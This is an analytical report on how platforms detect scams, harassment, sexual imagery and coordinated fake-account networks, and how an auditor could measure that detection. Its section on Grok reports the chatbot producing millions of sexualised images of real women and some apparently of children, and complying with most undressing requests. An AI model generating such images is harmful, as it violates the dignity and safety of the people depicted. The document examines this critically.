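An auditor could separate the causes of missed fraud by tracing scams through the platform's logs. Suppose banks supply 200 ads that cost their customers money. The platform's software never flagged 60 of them. It flagged another 50, but no one reviewed them before the victims paid. It flagged the remaining 90 too, but the platform knowingly let them run because the advertisers scored below the threshold for a ban or had special protection. Better classifiers or new rules might have stopped the 60, and more reviewers might have stopped the 50. To stop the other 90, the platform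 would have had to give up the revenue from them.

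## Checking the detection of harassment and sexual imagery

Platforms depend heavily on their reviewers and on reports from victims to detect harassment and non-consensual sexual imagery. A fraudster has to ask for money at some point, which gives a platform something to look for. Harassment may consist only of words, and the same words can be harmless from one sender and frightening from another. Software can usually recognise a nude, but the picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

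### Why harassment needs human judgment

"See you at the school gates tomorrow" is a friendly message from another parent, but a threat from a man the recipient has blocked twice. A model given only the text can't distinguish the two, which may be why GPT-4o missed 83% of the harassment in the CoPE test. A platform can give the model the history between the two accounts, but part of that history may have happened offline or on another app.

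Reviewers need local knowledge too. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* describes sexualised smear campaigns against the Pakistani journalist Asma Shirazi and a 2024 deepfake that led to widespread abuse of the politician Azma Bukhari. It adds that abusive Urdu posts often stay up after users report them. When anti-Muslim violence broke out in Sri Lanka in 2018, Facebook had "only two resource persons" to review posts in Sinhala, according to a consultancy that Meta hired. That shortage came from a failure to hire reviewers in the first place, so a count of layoffs would not reveal it.

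#### Mass attacks

In a mass attack, or pile-on, many accounts target one person at once. Suppose a journalist who normally gets 40 replies a day from strangers receives 3,000 in one evening. Most are something like "still waiting for your apology" or a laughing face. A reviewer who sees only one of these replies would rightly leave it up.

Software can detect a surge of replies to a journalist by comparing their number with her usual number and checking how many senders have never contacted her before. A footballer who scores a winning goal gets a similar surge, so someone has to read a sample of the replies together to decide whether they amount to an attack. If they do, the platform could restrict replies from strangers without deleting any posts. AI lets one person write 3,000 differently worded replies, which would defeat a tool that looks for repeated text but not one that counts replies.

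X told eSafety that it had no automated tool specifically designed to detect mass attacks, although such attacks could break its rules on targeted harassment. The answer covered January 2022 to May 2023, including nine months before Elon Musk's takeover, and eSafety does not report that Twitter had such a tool and lost it. Product priorities are therefore a more likely reason for the missing tool than the layoffs. But X had also lost 80% of the engineers who worked on safety, which could have made such a tool harder to build.

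#### Private messages and user reports

In the same 16 months, X identified 18 direct messages that broke its hateful conduct policy, all through user reports. It upheld about 13,600 reports of hateful conduct of all kinds from Australia alone. The count of 18 is evidence of how little X looked for abuse in direct messages. It doesn't measure how much abuse people received, since many recipients probably block the sender without reporting the message.

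The lack of automatic detection was a design choice, and privacy is a reasonable argument for not scanning private messages. But that choice makes the people who answer reports more important, and a shortage of them may explain why X took longer to respond after the takeover.

Giving outside experts a priority channel for reports can help a small team find serious cases. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must give priority to reports of illegal content from approved bodies called trusted flaggers. X told Australia's eSafety Commissioner that it had no trusted flagger programme for hateful conduct.

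Faster responses don't guarantee better decisions. In May 2026, X promised the UK regulator Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and 85% of them within 48 hours, according to News4Jax's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). X could meet both targets by rejecting every report immediately. It could also meet them by reviewing 85% of reports in six hours and the other 15% in five days, which averages about 23 hours.

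X met its targets in the first quarterly report, but Ofcom remained concerned about how well X removed illegal hate content (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). An auditor should measure how long decisions take and have specialists recheck a random sample of rejected reports, along with the surrounding conversations.

### Abuse of politicians on Facebook

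In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published *Safety Off*, a study of nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of Congress. It compared the six months before Meta's January 2025 rule changes with the six months after. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, the researchers chose 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats, classified the comments with two OpenAI models, and had people check the results.

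Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* reports the headline finding that abusive comments had tripled, from 24,000 to 78,000. But the total number of comments also rose steeply, so the last column of the table adjusts for that.

| Comments | Before | After | Change in number | Change as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments collected | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | +155% | |
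| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | +322% | about +66% |
| Hate | 6,900 | over 30,000 | about +335% | about +71% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | +154% | about 0% |

Politicians received four times as many threats, which matters to them even though they also received more harmless comments. But each type of abuse's share of all comments is more useful for judging detection. Bullying grew only as fast as comments in general, while threats and hate grew considerably faster. Meta had started recommending political posts more actively, which probably explains part of the increase in comments.

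The models' accuracy was about 79%, which probably means that people agreed with 79% of the models' flags. This reading is more likely because misclassifying 21% of all comments would have meant about 460,000 errors in the first period alone, far more than the 24,000 comments the models flagged. A steady rate of false alarms wouldn't change the trend much, but a change in how people phrased abuse could.

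The study also has no comparison group. The second period began as a new president took office, so political anger might have increased even under the old rules. The researchers could count only comments that were still online when they collected them. If they collected the comments from both periods at the same time, Meta and the politicians' staff would have had longer to remove the older ones, which would exaggerate the increase. The published counts also don't separate AI-written comments from others.

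Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta's figure covers all views of its content, so abuse of 100 politicians could rise sharply without affecting it. Meta had also narrowed its definition of hateful conduct. The Center for Countering Digital Hate uses the findings in a petition to Mark Zuckerberg.

Meta's decision to look for less abuse is a more likely cause than staffing. Its automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods, while user reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if all the extra reports had led to removals, they would have replaced less than 3% of the lost removals. Many of the comments that CCDH highlighted reportedly disappeared shortly before publication. If Meta removed them, they probably still broke its rules, and its staff could recognise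 the violations once someone pointed them out.

### How hash matching works and why new images escape it

Platforms find most known child abuse images by hash matching. One simple way to make a hash, or digital fingerprint, is to shrink a picture to a small grey grid and record which of each pair of neighbouring squares is lighter. This gives a string of, say, 64 ones and zeros. The hash of a resized copy might differ from the original's in three places, while the hash of an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. The platform could treat anything with fewer than eight differences as a match.

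A newly generated image has no match on a list of known abuse images because nobody has added it. The same is true when someone uses AI to undress a person in an ordinary holiday photo, since neither the original nor the altered version is on the list. Classifiers then have to estimate whether the picture is sexual and whether the person looks like a child, and reviewers have to decide the doubtful cases.

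After a reviewer confirms that a new image is illegal, the platform can add its hash to a list of known images and catch later copies automatically. Ten thousand new images may therefore need up to ten thousand decisions by reviewers, while the same number of known images may need none. When reviewers were unavailable during the 2020 lockdown, Instagram acted on half as much child exploitation content as before.

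On a platform that allows pornography, as X does, even a perfect nudity classifier couldn't identify abusive images of adults by itself. Someone also has to establish that the person shown didn't consent, and often only that person knows.

Counts of AI-made child abuse material are rising, but they measure different things. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its analysts assessed the videos, so these counts are good evidence of a large increase, though they include only the videos it found.

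The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before. Most came from Amazon, which had scanned data collected for training AI models, so the total can't be used as a count of newly generated images. Meta says Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent NCMEC over 2.6 million reports of child exploitation in the last quarter of 2025, but that figure doesn't separate AI-made material from the rest.

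### X and its detection vendor

A platform can lose detection capacity without dismissing anyone if it stops using an outside company's software. In June 2025, NBC reported that hundreds of posts an hour were advertising child sexual abuse material on X, after X and the vendor it used to detect such material had parted ways. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) reports that X said it would use its own technology but gave no details, and adds that NBC's findings suggest the replacement wasn't working well.

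The loss of the vendor is a plausible cause, but the timing doesn't prove it. A post that advertises such material may contain only code words and a link, which image matching would miss with or without the vendor. If X's own software was the cause, X most likely managed the change of tools poorly, and the earlier loss of safety engineers may have made it harder to build a good replacement.

An auditor can test hash matching without handling illegal material. The platform adds the hashes of 1,000 harmless test pictures to its list, and the auditor uploads resized, cropped and recompressed copies. If the old system caught 950 of them and the new one catches 700, the new system is worse at matching, regardless of any change in staffing. The platform should run this test before it ends the contract for the old system.

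### The Grok images

In December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added the image-editing tools of its chatbot Grok to X. Anyone with an account could then ask Grok to alter a photo of a real person, and the result appeared publicly. Within weeks, users were asking it to undress women and children on an enormous scale.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual, using different definitions.

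| Source | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Sexualised images of women, over nine days | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of men, women or children, over 11 days | 65% | 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% | No total given |

The New York Times (2026) calls its estimate conservative. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains that CCDH's figure comes from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed a separate set of more than 20,000 images. None of these figures is a count of illegal images, because some of the people shown may have consented and some sexualised images are legal.

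The most widely quoted number, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is less certain. CCDH's sample contained 101 images that probably showed children, and CCDH scaled that count up to 23,338. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and the AI that helped classify the images can also misjudge age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls them at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but a sexualised image of someone who looks young may not meet the legal definition. Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images", which doesn't contradict CCDH's estimate because many of the pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear.

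#### The safety team and its warnings

The best account of the staffing is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Two people familiar with the matter told the *Post* that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams.

Vergnolle compares the team's size with Grok's estimated 83.5 million monthly users, but the team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, not to review images. X also had its own safety staff.

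Those staff repeatedly warned managers that X's AI tools could produce sexual images of children and celebrities, and they had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. A post in June 2025 about Grok undressing women had more than 27 million views. One worker estimated that Grok had been complying with about 90% of requests to undress someone since that spring. Three senior leaders responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving, around the time X was getting the new tools.

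X could not have solved the problem by adding reviewers to check images after they appeared. Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. If each reviewer made 30 decisions an hour, X would have needed 380 reviewers on duty day and night, or about 1,600 full-time employees, just to look at each image once. In May 2023, it had about 2,350 moderators worldwide for every kind of abuse. Blocking the requests inside Grok would have needed far fewer people.

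The most likely causes are therefore the product's design and xAI's decision to loosen its limits on sexual content. Staffing probably mattered mainly because a larger and more influential safety team might have stopped or delayed the launch. But X's existing staff had warned managers without success, so more people might not have changed the decision.

#### X's response and the regulators

X put much of the responsibility on users. A spokesperson told TechSpot that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X still has to find the images and decide which are illegal before it can punish those users.

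In mid-January, X changed the product and said that Grok's account on X would no longer let anyone alter photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports. X also promised to block users from generating such images wherever they were illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that US users could still make them in the separate Grok app. Reuters later found that Grok was producing sexualised images even when users told it the subject hadn't consented.

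Researchers who look only at Grok's posts on X will miss some of the abuse. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports an Internet Watch Foundation finding that people used the separate Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says that AI-generated sexual images on X go far beyond Grok and that X blocked the group's research into them.

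Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January and welcomed the company's changes three days later. By 14 October, it had issued no provisional finding against X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material. During the investigation, Ofcom also found that people using some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it.

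The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December. Vergnolle, who has studied X's risk assessments under the DSA, writes that X did not mention or assess Grok as a risk in any of the three annual reports. In one, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as low risk. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, platforms would find it harder to leave a new AI tool out of their assessments.

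Neither regulator has found that staff cuts caused the episode. An auditor can test Grok directly by sending it the same editing requests each month, using photos of consenting adults, and recording how many it carries out. Only bodies with legal authority should run similar tests for child abuse material.

### Nudify apps and sextortion

Nudify apps use AI to make fake nudes from ordinary photos. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed more than 344,000 ads for them from Facebook and Instagram. It also sent cease-and-desist letters to 46 companies that had advertised such apps.

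Like other removal counts, the 344,000 figure doesn't show how many ads Meta missed. If those 46 companies had placed all 344,000 ads, each would have placed about 7,500 on average. An investigator who gets one such company off the platform could therefore make thousands of decisions about individual ads unnecessary.

Meta's rules already banned the ads, so loose rules don't explain them. The most likely causes are the same two that lead to scam ads, unverified advertisers and the revenue Meta earns from ads it misses. More investigators would help, but verifying advertisers would probably prevent more of these ads.

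Sextortion is blackmail in which someone threatens to publish intimate images. Blackmailers once usually had to trick the victim into sending a real picture, but they can now make a fake from a school photo. Meta (2026) announced on 4 December that it had worked with law enforcement to remove more than 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months, or about 20,000 a day.

Meta's removals may be a considerable success, but the total could also rise because blackmailers open more accounts. If even 1% of the removals were mistakes, 18,000 people would have lost their accounts. An auditor would learn more from the number of people each account had contacted before Meta removed it. A falling number would mean that Meta was finding blackmailers sooner.

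Handling sextortion probably depends more on staff than handling the Grok case does. The threats arrive in private messages, frightened teenagers may need a quick answer to a report, and police need someone at the platform to work with. But Meta's announcement is not evidence of a failure, and there are no public figures on response times before and after its layoffs. Staffing is the first thing to check, but it has not been shown to be a cause.

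### The 48-hour deadline

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these platform requirements.

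Hash matching can find copies of a reported image, but the first request needs more judgment. Staff have to locate the image, check that the request is complete, and decide whether the law covers it. They also have to work at weekends because the deadline includes them.

Suppose a platform gets 1,200 requests a day and each takes ten minutes to review. It needs 25 reviewers working eight hours a day. If it cuts the number of reviewers to 20, they can handle 960 requests a day, and the backlog grows by 240 a day. After eight days the backlog reaches 1,920 requests, which is two days' work, and new requests start missing the deadline. A regulator who checked only the first week would find full compliance.

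The platform could meet the deadline by removing everything reported. The Act protects platforms from liability for removing material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, so this would be a cheap response to a staff shortage. It would help real victims, but people could misuse the process to take down journalism or legal images. An auditor should therefore check what share of requests a person reviewed and what share of removals were wrong, as well as the time taken.

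The 48-hour removal deadline also starts only when somebody complains, so it can't help a woman who doesn't know that a fake exists. It also does little to stop a tool from producing more. At its rate in early January, Grok would have made more than 540,000 sexualised images in 48 hours. Other regulators are trying to act earlier. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading, and an EU ban on nudification tools took effect in early December.

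## Checking the detection of coordinated fake accounts

A fake nude breaks a platform's rules on its own, but most posts by fake accounts don't. "My electricity bill has doubled since they built that data centre" is an ordinary complaint from someone who lives nearby, but part of an influence operation if a contractor abroad posts it from 200 accounts with invented names. Investigators can't find the network by reviewing posts one at a time, so they have to look at how the accounts relate to each other.

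### From a lead to an attribution

Someone first has to suspect a group of accounts, and the lead often comes from outside the platform. Meta found a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute after OpenAI shared information about it. A tip from another company also led Meta to a network run by the Pakistani military's public relations wing, according to Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) credits Meta with leads on several campaigns that Google removed.

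Investigators then check what the accounts have in common, such as devices, internet addresses, payment cards and links to the same websites. Careful operators hide much of this. One Iranian network aimed at Nigeria and South Africa used clean devices and proxy servers, which make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. But operators also leave clues in their behaviour. Russians who targeted Hungary's 2026 election renamed several dormant Pages at the same time, just before their campaign began, which unconnected local news outlets would be unlikely to do.

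The timing of posts can reveal coordination just as clearly. Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, is a Russian-aligned campaign that makes fake news videos with stolen media logos. *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), by ISD, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, describes two sets of bots that spread the videos on X. One set made all its reposts within the same minute, while the other made one repost a minute for hours.

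Checking less obvious patterns requires calculating how likely they are to occur by chance. Suppose two accounts repost the same 20 posts in a month. If each reposted at a random moment within a ten-hour window, the chance of both reposting a given post within a minute of each other would be about 1 in 300. Fifteen such matches out of 20 would be too many to be a coincidence. The accounts might still belong to honest users, such as colleagues at a charity who share a scheduling tool, so a person has to review them before the platform removes them.

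The last step is to judge who is behind the network. DiResta used to study such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that has since closed. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta explains that internet addresses and login patterns may show that a network operates from China without showing who runs it or whether the government directs it. Knowledge of old cases helps. Meta connected one recent Russian network with Doppelganger, a Russian campaign it has tracked since 2022, partly because both had used the same contractor.

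### How a rewrite hides a copied post

A simple way to find copied posts is to split each one into overlapping pairs of neighbouring words and count the pairs that two posts share. A network might publish these three:

- **A:** The new power plant will double your electricity bill by next winter.
- **B:** The new power plant will double your electricity bill before next winter.
- **C:** Once that plant opens, families here could pay twice as much for energy.

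Posts A and B contain 11 pairs each and share nine of them. Together they have 13 different pairs, so their similarity is 9/13, or 69%. C makes the same claim but shares no pairs with A, so their similarity is 0%, the same as for two unrelated posts. Software that links posts above 50% would connect A with B but miss C.

Someone once had to write each version of C by hand, but an LLM can produce a thousand in minutes. Software that compares posts by meaning would link C to A, but it would also link both to posts by real residents who worry about their bills. If 200 fake accounts join 5,000 real people with the same complaint, matching by meaning produces a list of 5,200 accounts, of which only about 4% are fake.

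Operators don't always use AI this carefully. A pro-Ukrainian network run from Bulgaria used LLMs to write unique articles for its fake news sites, but one cluster of its accounts posted identical text in quick succession. CheckFirst's *Roska bridge* (2026) describes apparently AI-generated news sources that carried pro-Russian material from the social network Mastodon to Bluesky. These sources reposted each other and used the same page layout, two signals that AI-written text doesn't hide.

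Some operators are now also disguising their behaviour. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. According to Cyber Security News, it found that the accounts were posting half as much and that their operators were reusing older accounts and imitating human sleep patterns. Two Six sells this kind of analysis, so it benefits if the threat looks sophisticated. Hijacked accounts pose a similar problem. In May 2026, The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* reported that Matryoshka posts were appearing on the accounts of real people, including one who mostly used his to share his own stories. A check for new or empty accounts would miss these, though a login from an unfamiliar device might still reveal the hijacking.

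Every network in Meta's August 2026 report used some generative AI, and Meta says it still found them through behaviour, technical signals and network analysis. That is encouraging, but the report wouldn't include a network that had hidden those signals.

Researchers have also warned of malicious AI swarms, networks in which AI agents run the accounts, keep separate identities, coordinate and adapt to whatever gets a response. Such a network might never repeat a sentence or post from several accounts at the same time, but it would still need accounts, internet connections and a common goal, which investigators could look for. The closest case in Meta's reports is an Israeli influence-for-hire operation whose automated accounts used AI to write comments that fitted each conversation. Meta says it hasn't yet seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale, but it doesn't expect the defenders'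 advantage to last indefinitely.

### Why losing a few investigators matters

If a platform with 1,000 reviewers and ten investigators dismisses four of each, it loses 0.4% of its review capacity and 40% of its investigative capacity. If one of those four investigators was the only person who followed Iranian operations in Azerbaijani, the platform may stop finding them. In late 2025 Meta removed one such network with 727 Facebook and Instagram accounts, so failing to investigate a single network can leave hundreds of accounts in place.

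Software that investigators built keeps working after they leave, at least for a while. Meta designs defences against Doppelganger and says they block most of its ads before anyone sees them. But operators change their methods once a platform removes them. The Iranians behind a network aimed at the United States soon returned to Instagram with simpler accounts that mostly posted comments. Meta's software removed some of those accounts, and staff had to remove the rest.

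Meta says image-recognition tools help its investigators of terrorist and criminal groups find violating content about ten times faster, so it could reasonably argue that AI lets a smaller team do more. These tools would help an investigator with an open case, but they can't fully replace someone who knows which cases to open.

X is the clearest example of a platform losing such a team. Former employees and experts told the BBC, in a report republished by HSToday, that most of Twitter's specialists in state-run influence campaigns resigned or were laid off after the takeover. The BBC found hundreds of Russian and Chinese propaganda accounts thriving on the site, but didn't measure how many there had been before. Hickey and colleagues found no significant change in posting by coordinated accounts.

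### What Meta's reports show

Meta published reports on coordinated networks monthly for most of 2020 and 2021, then quarterly from 2022. It skipped the second quarter of 2025 while it changed the format. Since 2026 it has reported twice a year, which it attributes to the timing of EU reporting requirements. The new reports also cover scams, nudify apps, drug cartels and spyware. Meta says it still aims to report comprehensively on coordinated networks, so the number of networks it reports is more informative than the number of scam cases it chooses to describe.

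| When Meta removed the networks | Networks described | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| April–September 2025 | About 7 | 3.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 6 | 6 |
| Mainly January–June 2026 | At least 12 | 6 |

The first figure comes from SC Media's *Meta takes down covert propaganda networks*. The report for late 2025 mentions eight networks but describes six. On either count, Meta announced more networks per quarter as its reports became less frequent, so the table shows no sign of weaker detection before 2026. It can't show the effect of the May 2026 layoffs because it mostly covers earlier months. The next report, due in 2027, will be the first to reflect the layoffs.

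A count also gives a tiny network the same weight as a large one. The next table shows how much the networks differed in audience size and in how long they had been active.

| Network | Reported use of AI | Followers | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, aimed at the US | Profile pictures | 41,000 on Instagram | Months old on Meta's apps; almost no real engagement |
| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan | None described | 34,000 on Instagram | Active since 2022 |
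| Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator | None described | 238,000 on Facebook Pages | Active since early 2025; wide organic reach |
| Israeli influence-for-hire firm | Automated comments | 248,000 on Instagram | Established fake brands in several countries |
| International Burke Institute | Faces, videos, biographies and research | About 200 on each app | Hardly any audience |

Meta says its systems caught the first of these networks early, although the same operation had apparently been running on X since 2024. The network aimed at Azerbaijan lasted about three years. The network in the table that used AI most elaborately had the fewest followers, which suggests that convincing personas don't attract an audience by themselves. Follower counts can include fake accounts, so they may overstate how many people saw the posts.

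Meta's August report doesn't give a start date for most of the networks it covers. If it gave one for every network, an auditor could calculate how long each had been active when Meta removed it. An increase in that time after a cut to the trust and safety team would be much better evidence of weaker detection than a change in the number of networks removed.

### What TikTok, Google and X publish

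TikTok has published separate reports on influence campaigns since May 2024, according to The Boston Globe (2024), and in 2025 TikTok (2025) referred to monthly disclosures. TikTok sometimes presents these findings alongside much larger counts of removed accounts. South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections* reports that, around the 2025 election, TikTok announced it had shut down three covert networks and removed more than a million fake or spam accounts. The three networks are better evidence of investigators' work than the million accounts, since software can remove spam accounts in bulk.

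Google's bulletins list each campaign's language, political message and number of YouTube channels removed, and usually the country behind it. The entries for the first quarter of 2026 add up to about 15,700 channels. PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations* gives a total of 18,532 for the third quarter of 2025, so the later total is 15% lower. That decline is weak evidence about detection, because a single Chinese network made up 38% of the later total. Google removed 1,096 of that network's channels in March and 5,090 in May, according to its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026). The bulletins don't include audience figures for any of the channels.

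Twitter once published more data on coordinated fake accounts than other platforms did. By late 2021, it had released 37 datasets on state-linked campaigns from 17 countries, with more than 200 million tweets, according to Twitter's *Disclosing state-linked information operations we've removed* (2021). Outsiders could study the posts and check Twitter's conclusions. Twitter gave researchers six more datasets on 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company.

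In 2026 X announced what DiResta calls its first public takedown in years, of a bot farm with about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. X didn't say what the rest did or how many people any of the accounts reached. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had described what looks like part of the same network nearly three months earlier, in much more detail.

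*X claims massive purge of 800 million bot accounts in 2024* (2026) reports that X says it suspended 800 million accounts that year. That may reflect a lot of successful work against spam. But a network of 200,000 accounts would make up only 0.025% of the total, so X could miss many such networks without any visible change in the figure.

### Tests with bought accounts

Outsiders can test part of a platform's detection by buying fake engagement and watching how much of it disappears. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes such a test, which the three researchers ran in late 2025 for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. For about €250 they bought roughly 100,000 likes, comments, shares and views for 126 harmless posts. The sellers delivered them through 30,011 fake accounts.

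| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement gone after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russia) | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% |

TikTok has two figures because the study's text and table are inconsistent. Both columns matter because, as on Bluesky, a platform can remove over half the accounts and still count the likes they had given.

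X did better than every other Western platform, despite having made the deepest documented cuts to its safety staff. On average, the platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. These are good results for automated detection, and they are evidence against the claim that X can no longer find bots.

X did far worse at removing fake accounts that were reported to it. After five weeks, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, and X removed only 2.5% of them within five days. Facebook removed nearly a quarter, the most of any platform. The reported accounts had already escaped X's software, so they were probably harder to recognise and needed a person to examine them. That fits a platform with good software and too few people. X removed a smaller share than in the previous test, in 2024, but both tests came after the takeover layoffs, so the drop doesn't show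 the layoffs' effect. The centre has published this measure since 2019, so an auditor could compare X's results from before and after the layoffs.

TikTok removed the fake activity on posts that the researchers sent it directly but left similar activity on the others. An auditor who tests a platform only by sending it examples could therefore greatly overestimate how well it removes fake activity.

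Bought likes are also much cruder than a covert political network, because the sellers want to fill orders cheaply and don't need their accounts to survive for years. A platform that scores well in this test can catch bulk manipulation, but it might still have missed the Burke Institute.

### Russian campaigns that researchers tracked

Several groups have followed known Russian campaigns to see what platforms removed.

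| Material followed | Platform | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,366 accounts linked to Doppelganger, June 2024 | X | About half suspended by early September |
| Sample of Operation Overload posts, early 2025 | X | 20% removed |
| Sample of Operation Overload posts, April–June 2025 | X | 73% removed |
| The same campaign, April–June 2025 | TikTok and Bluesky | Over 90% removed |
| 125 posts reported for breaching EU sanctions, 2025 | X | One removed |
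| Six fake news videos about Sweden's election, August 2026 | X | Removed after six days |

The 2024 figure comes from Science Feedback's *Twitter/X fails to act on Doppelganger-related notices*, and ISD collected the Operation Overload samples. ISD suggests that the improvement from 20% to 73% in one quarter may have happened because platforms investigated more, or because the campaign had become predictable enough for their software to catch. ISD found the posts by looking for the campaign's known habits, so both ISD and the platforms may have missed posts that broke the pattern.

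The test with 125 posts is better evidence of how X applies EU sanctions than of how well it finds hidden networks. Science Feedback's *Flagged and Ignored* explains that the posts included programmes from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which the EU has sanctioned. An account that openly shares an RT documentary isn't necessarily fake. X replied in nearly every case that it had found no breach of EU law. Seven of its replies came within two minutes, which suggests that software handled the reports.

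The Swedish case is more relevant to the question. Matryoshka published the six videos on X on 18 August 2026, and Swedish public radio and television covered them the next day. In *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, Nazari and Smirnova report that they flagged the videos as illegal impersonation on 22 August. X refused to remove them on 23 August, saying the videos didn't qualify for removal as scams or fraud, but took them down on 24 August. "Unimpeded" in the title is therefore too strong, though the campaign had already peaked by then. Nazari and Smirnova say Bluesky now generally removes the same campaign's posts before they gain much visibility.

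They also noticed that when Matryoshka posted videos about German state elections earlier, X appeared to restrict many of the accounts that reposted them, but did not consistently restrict the accounts that first published them. Software can easily detect bots that repost in unison, but recognising an account that publishes one video and then stops posting takes more knowledge of the campaign.

Some networks stay active from one election to the next. Alliance4Europe's *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X* describes accounts, many run from Nigeria and Ghana, that boosted political posts around the Dutch election of October 2025. About five months later, some of the same accounts promoted pro-Orbán and pro-Russian posts before Hungary's election. X had months to find these accounts, even if it missed them during the Dutch election.

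### How many people the campaigns reach

Most of these campaigns reach few real people. The six networks in Twitter's last datasets posted 705,864 tweets aimed at the 2022 US midterms, and 84% of those tweets got no likes. ISD found no notable organic engagement with the Operation Overload posts that were still online, and those on Bluesky averaged less than one like each. In Sweden, each video had between 133,000 and 211,000 views, but Nazari and Smirnova think fake accounts produced a substantial share of those views.

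DiResta sums this up as "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". ISD recommends that researchers stop reporting on Operation Overload unless it gains a real audience or changes tactics, because its operators may be partly seeking publicity. They send their own fakes to fact-checkers, apparently hoping for a public debunking.

Losing some investigators would probably do users little harm when campaigns are crude, and a platform could use these findings to argue that this is true in general. But low reach is partly a result of detection, since a post removed within hours has little time to spread. Ruposters also built a large following before Meta removed it, and some Matryoshka videos reached far more people after real influencers shared them. The average campaign doesn't show how much damage one successful, undetected campaign could do shortly before an election.

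### What a fall in takedowns can mean

A platform can announce fewer takedowns because there is less abuse, because it detects less of it, or because it has stopped reporting takedowns publicly. Doppelganger stopped its activity on Meta's apps for more than a month in early 2026 and then resumed, so a drop in removals that February would have reflected the operators' decision rather than weaker detection. In mid-2025, Meta published no reports, but only because it was changing their format.

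At X, there is evidence of weaker detection as well as less disclosure. By early 2024, X had largely withdrawn from the meetings where companies share information about networks of fake accounts, according to a *Washington Post* analysis that the Press Herald republished. Meta had publicly listed accounts from networks it had removed, and the Stanford researchers found dozens of them still active on X, including 81 linked to China. X could have found these accounts by checking Meta's list.

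If a platform announces 12 networks of fake accounts one year and six the next, an auditor can often tell why the number fell by comparing what the platform found with what outsiders found independently.

| | First year | Next year: less abuse | Next year: less detection | Next year: less disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks the platform announced | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Networks it removed | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
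| Networks outsiders found | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
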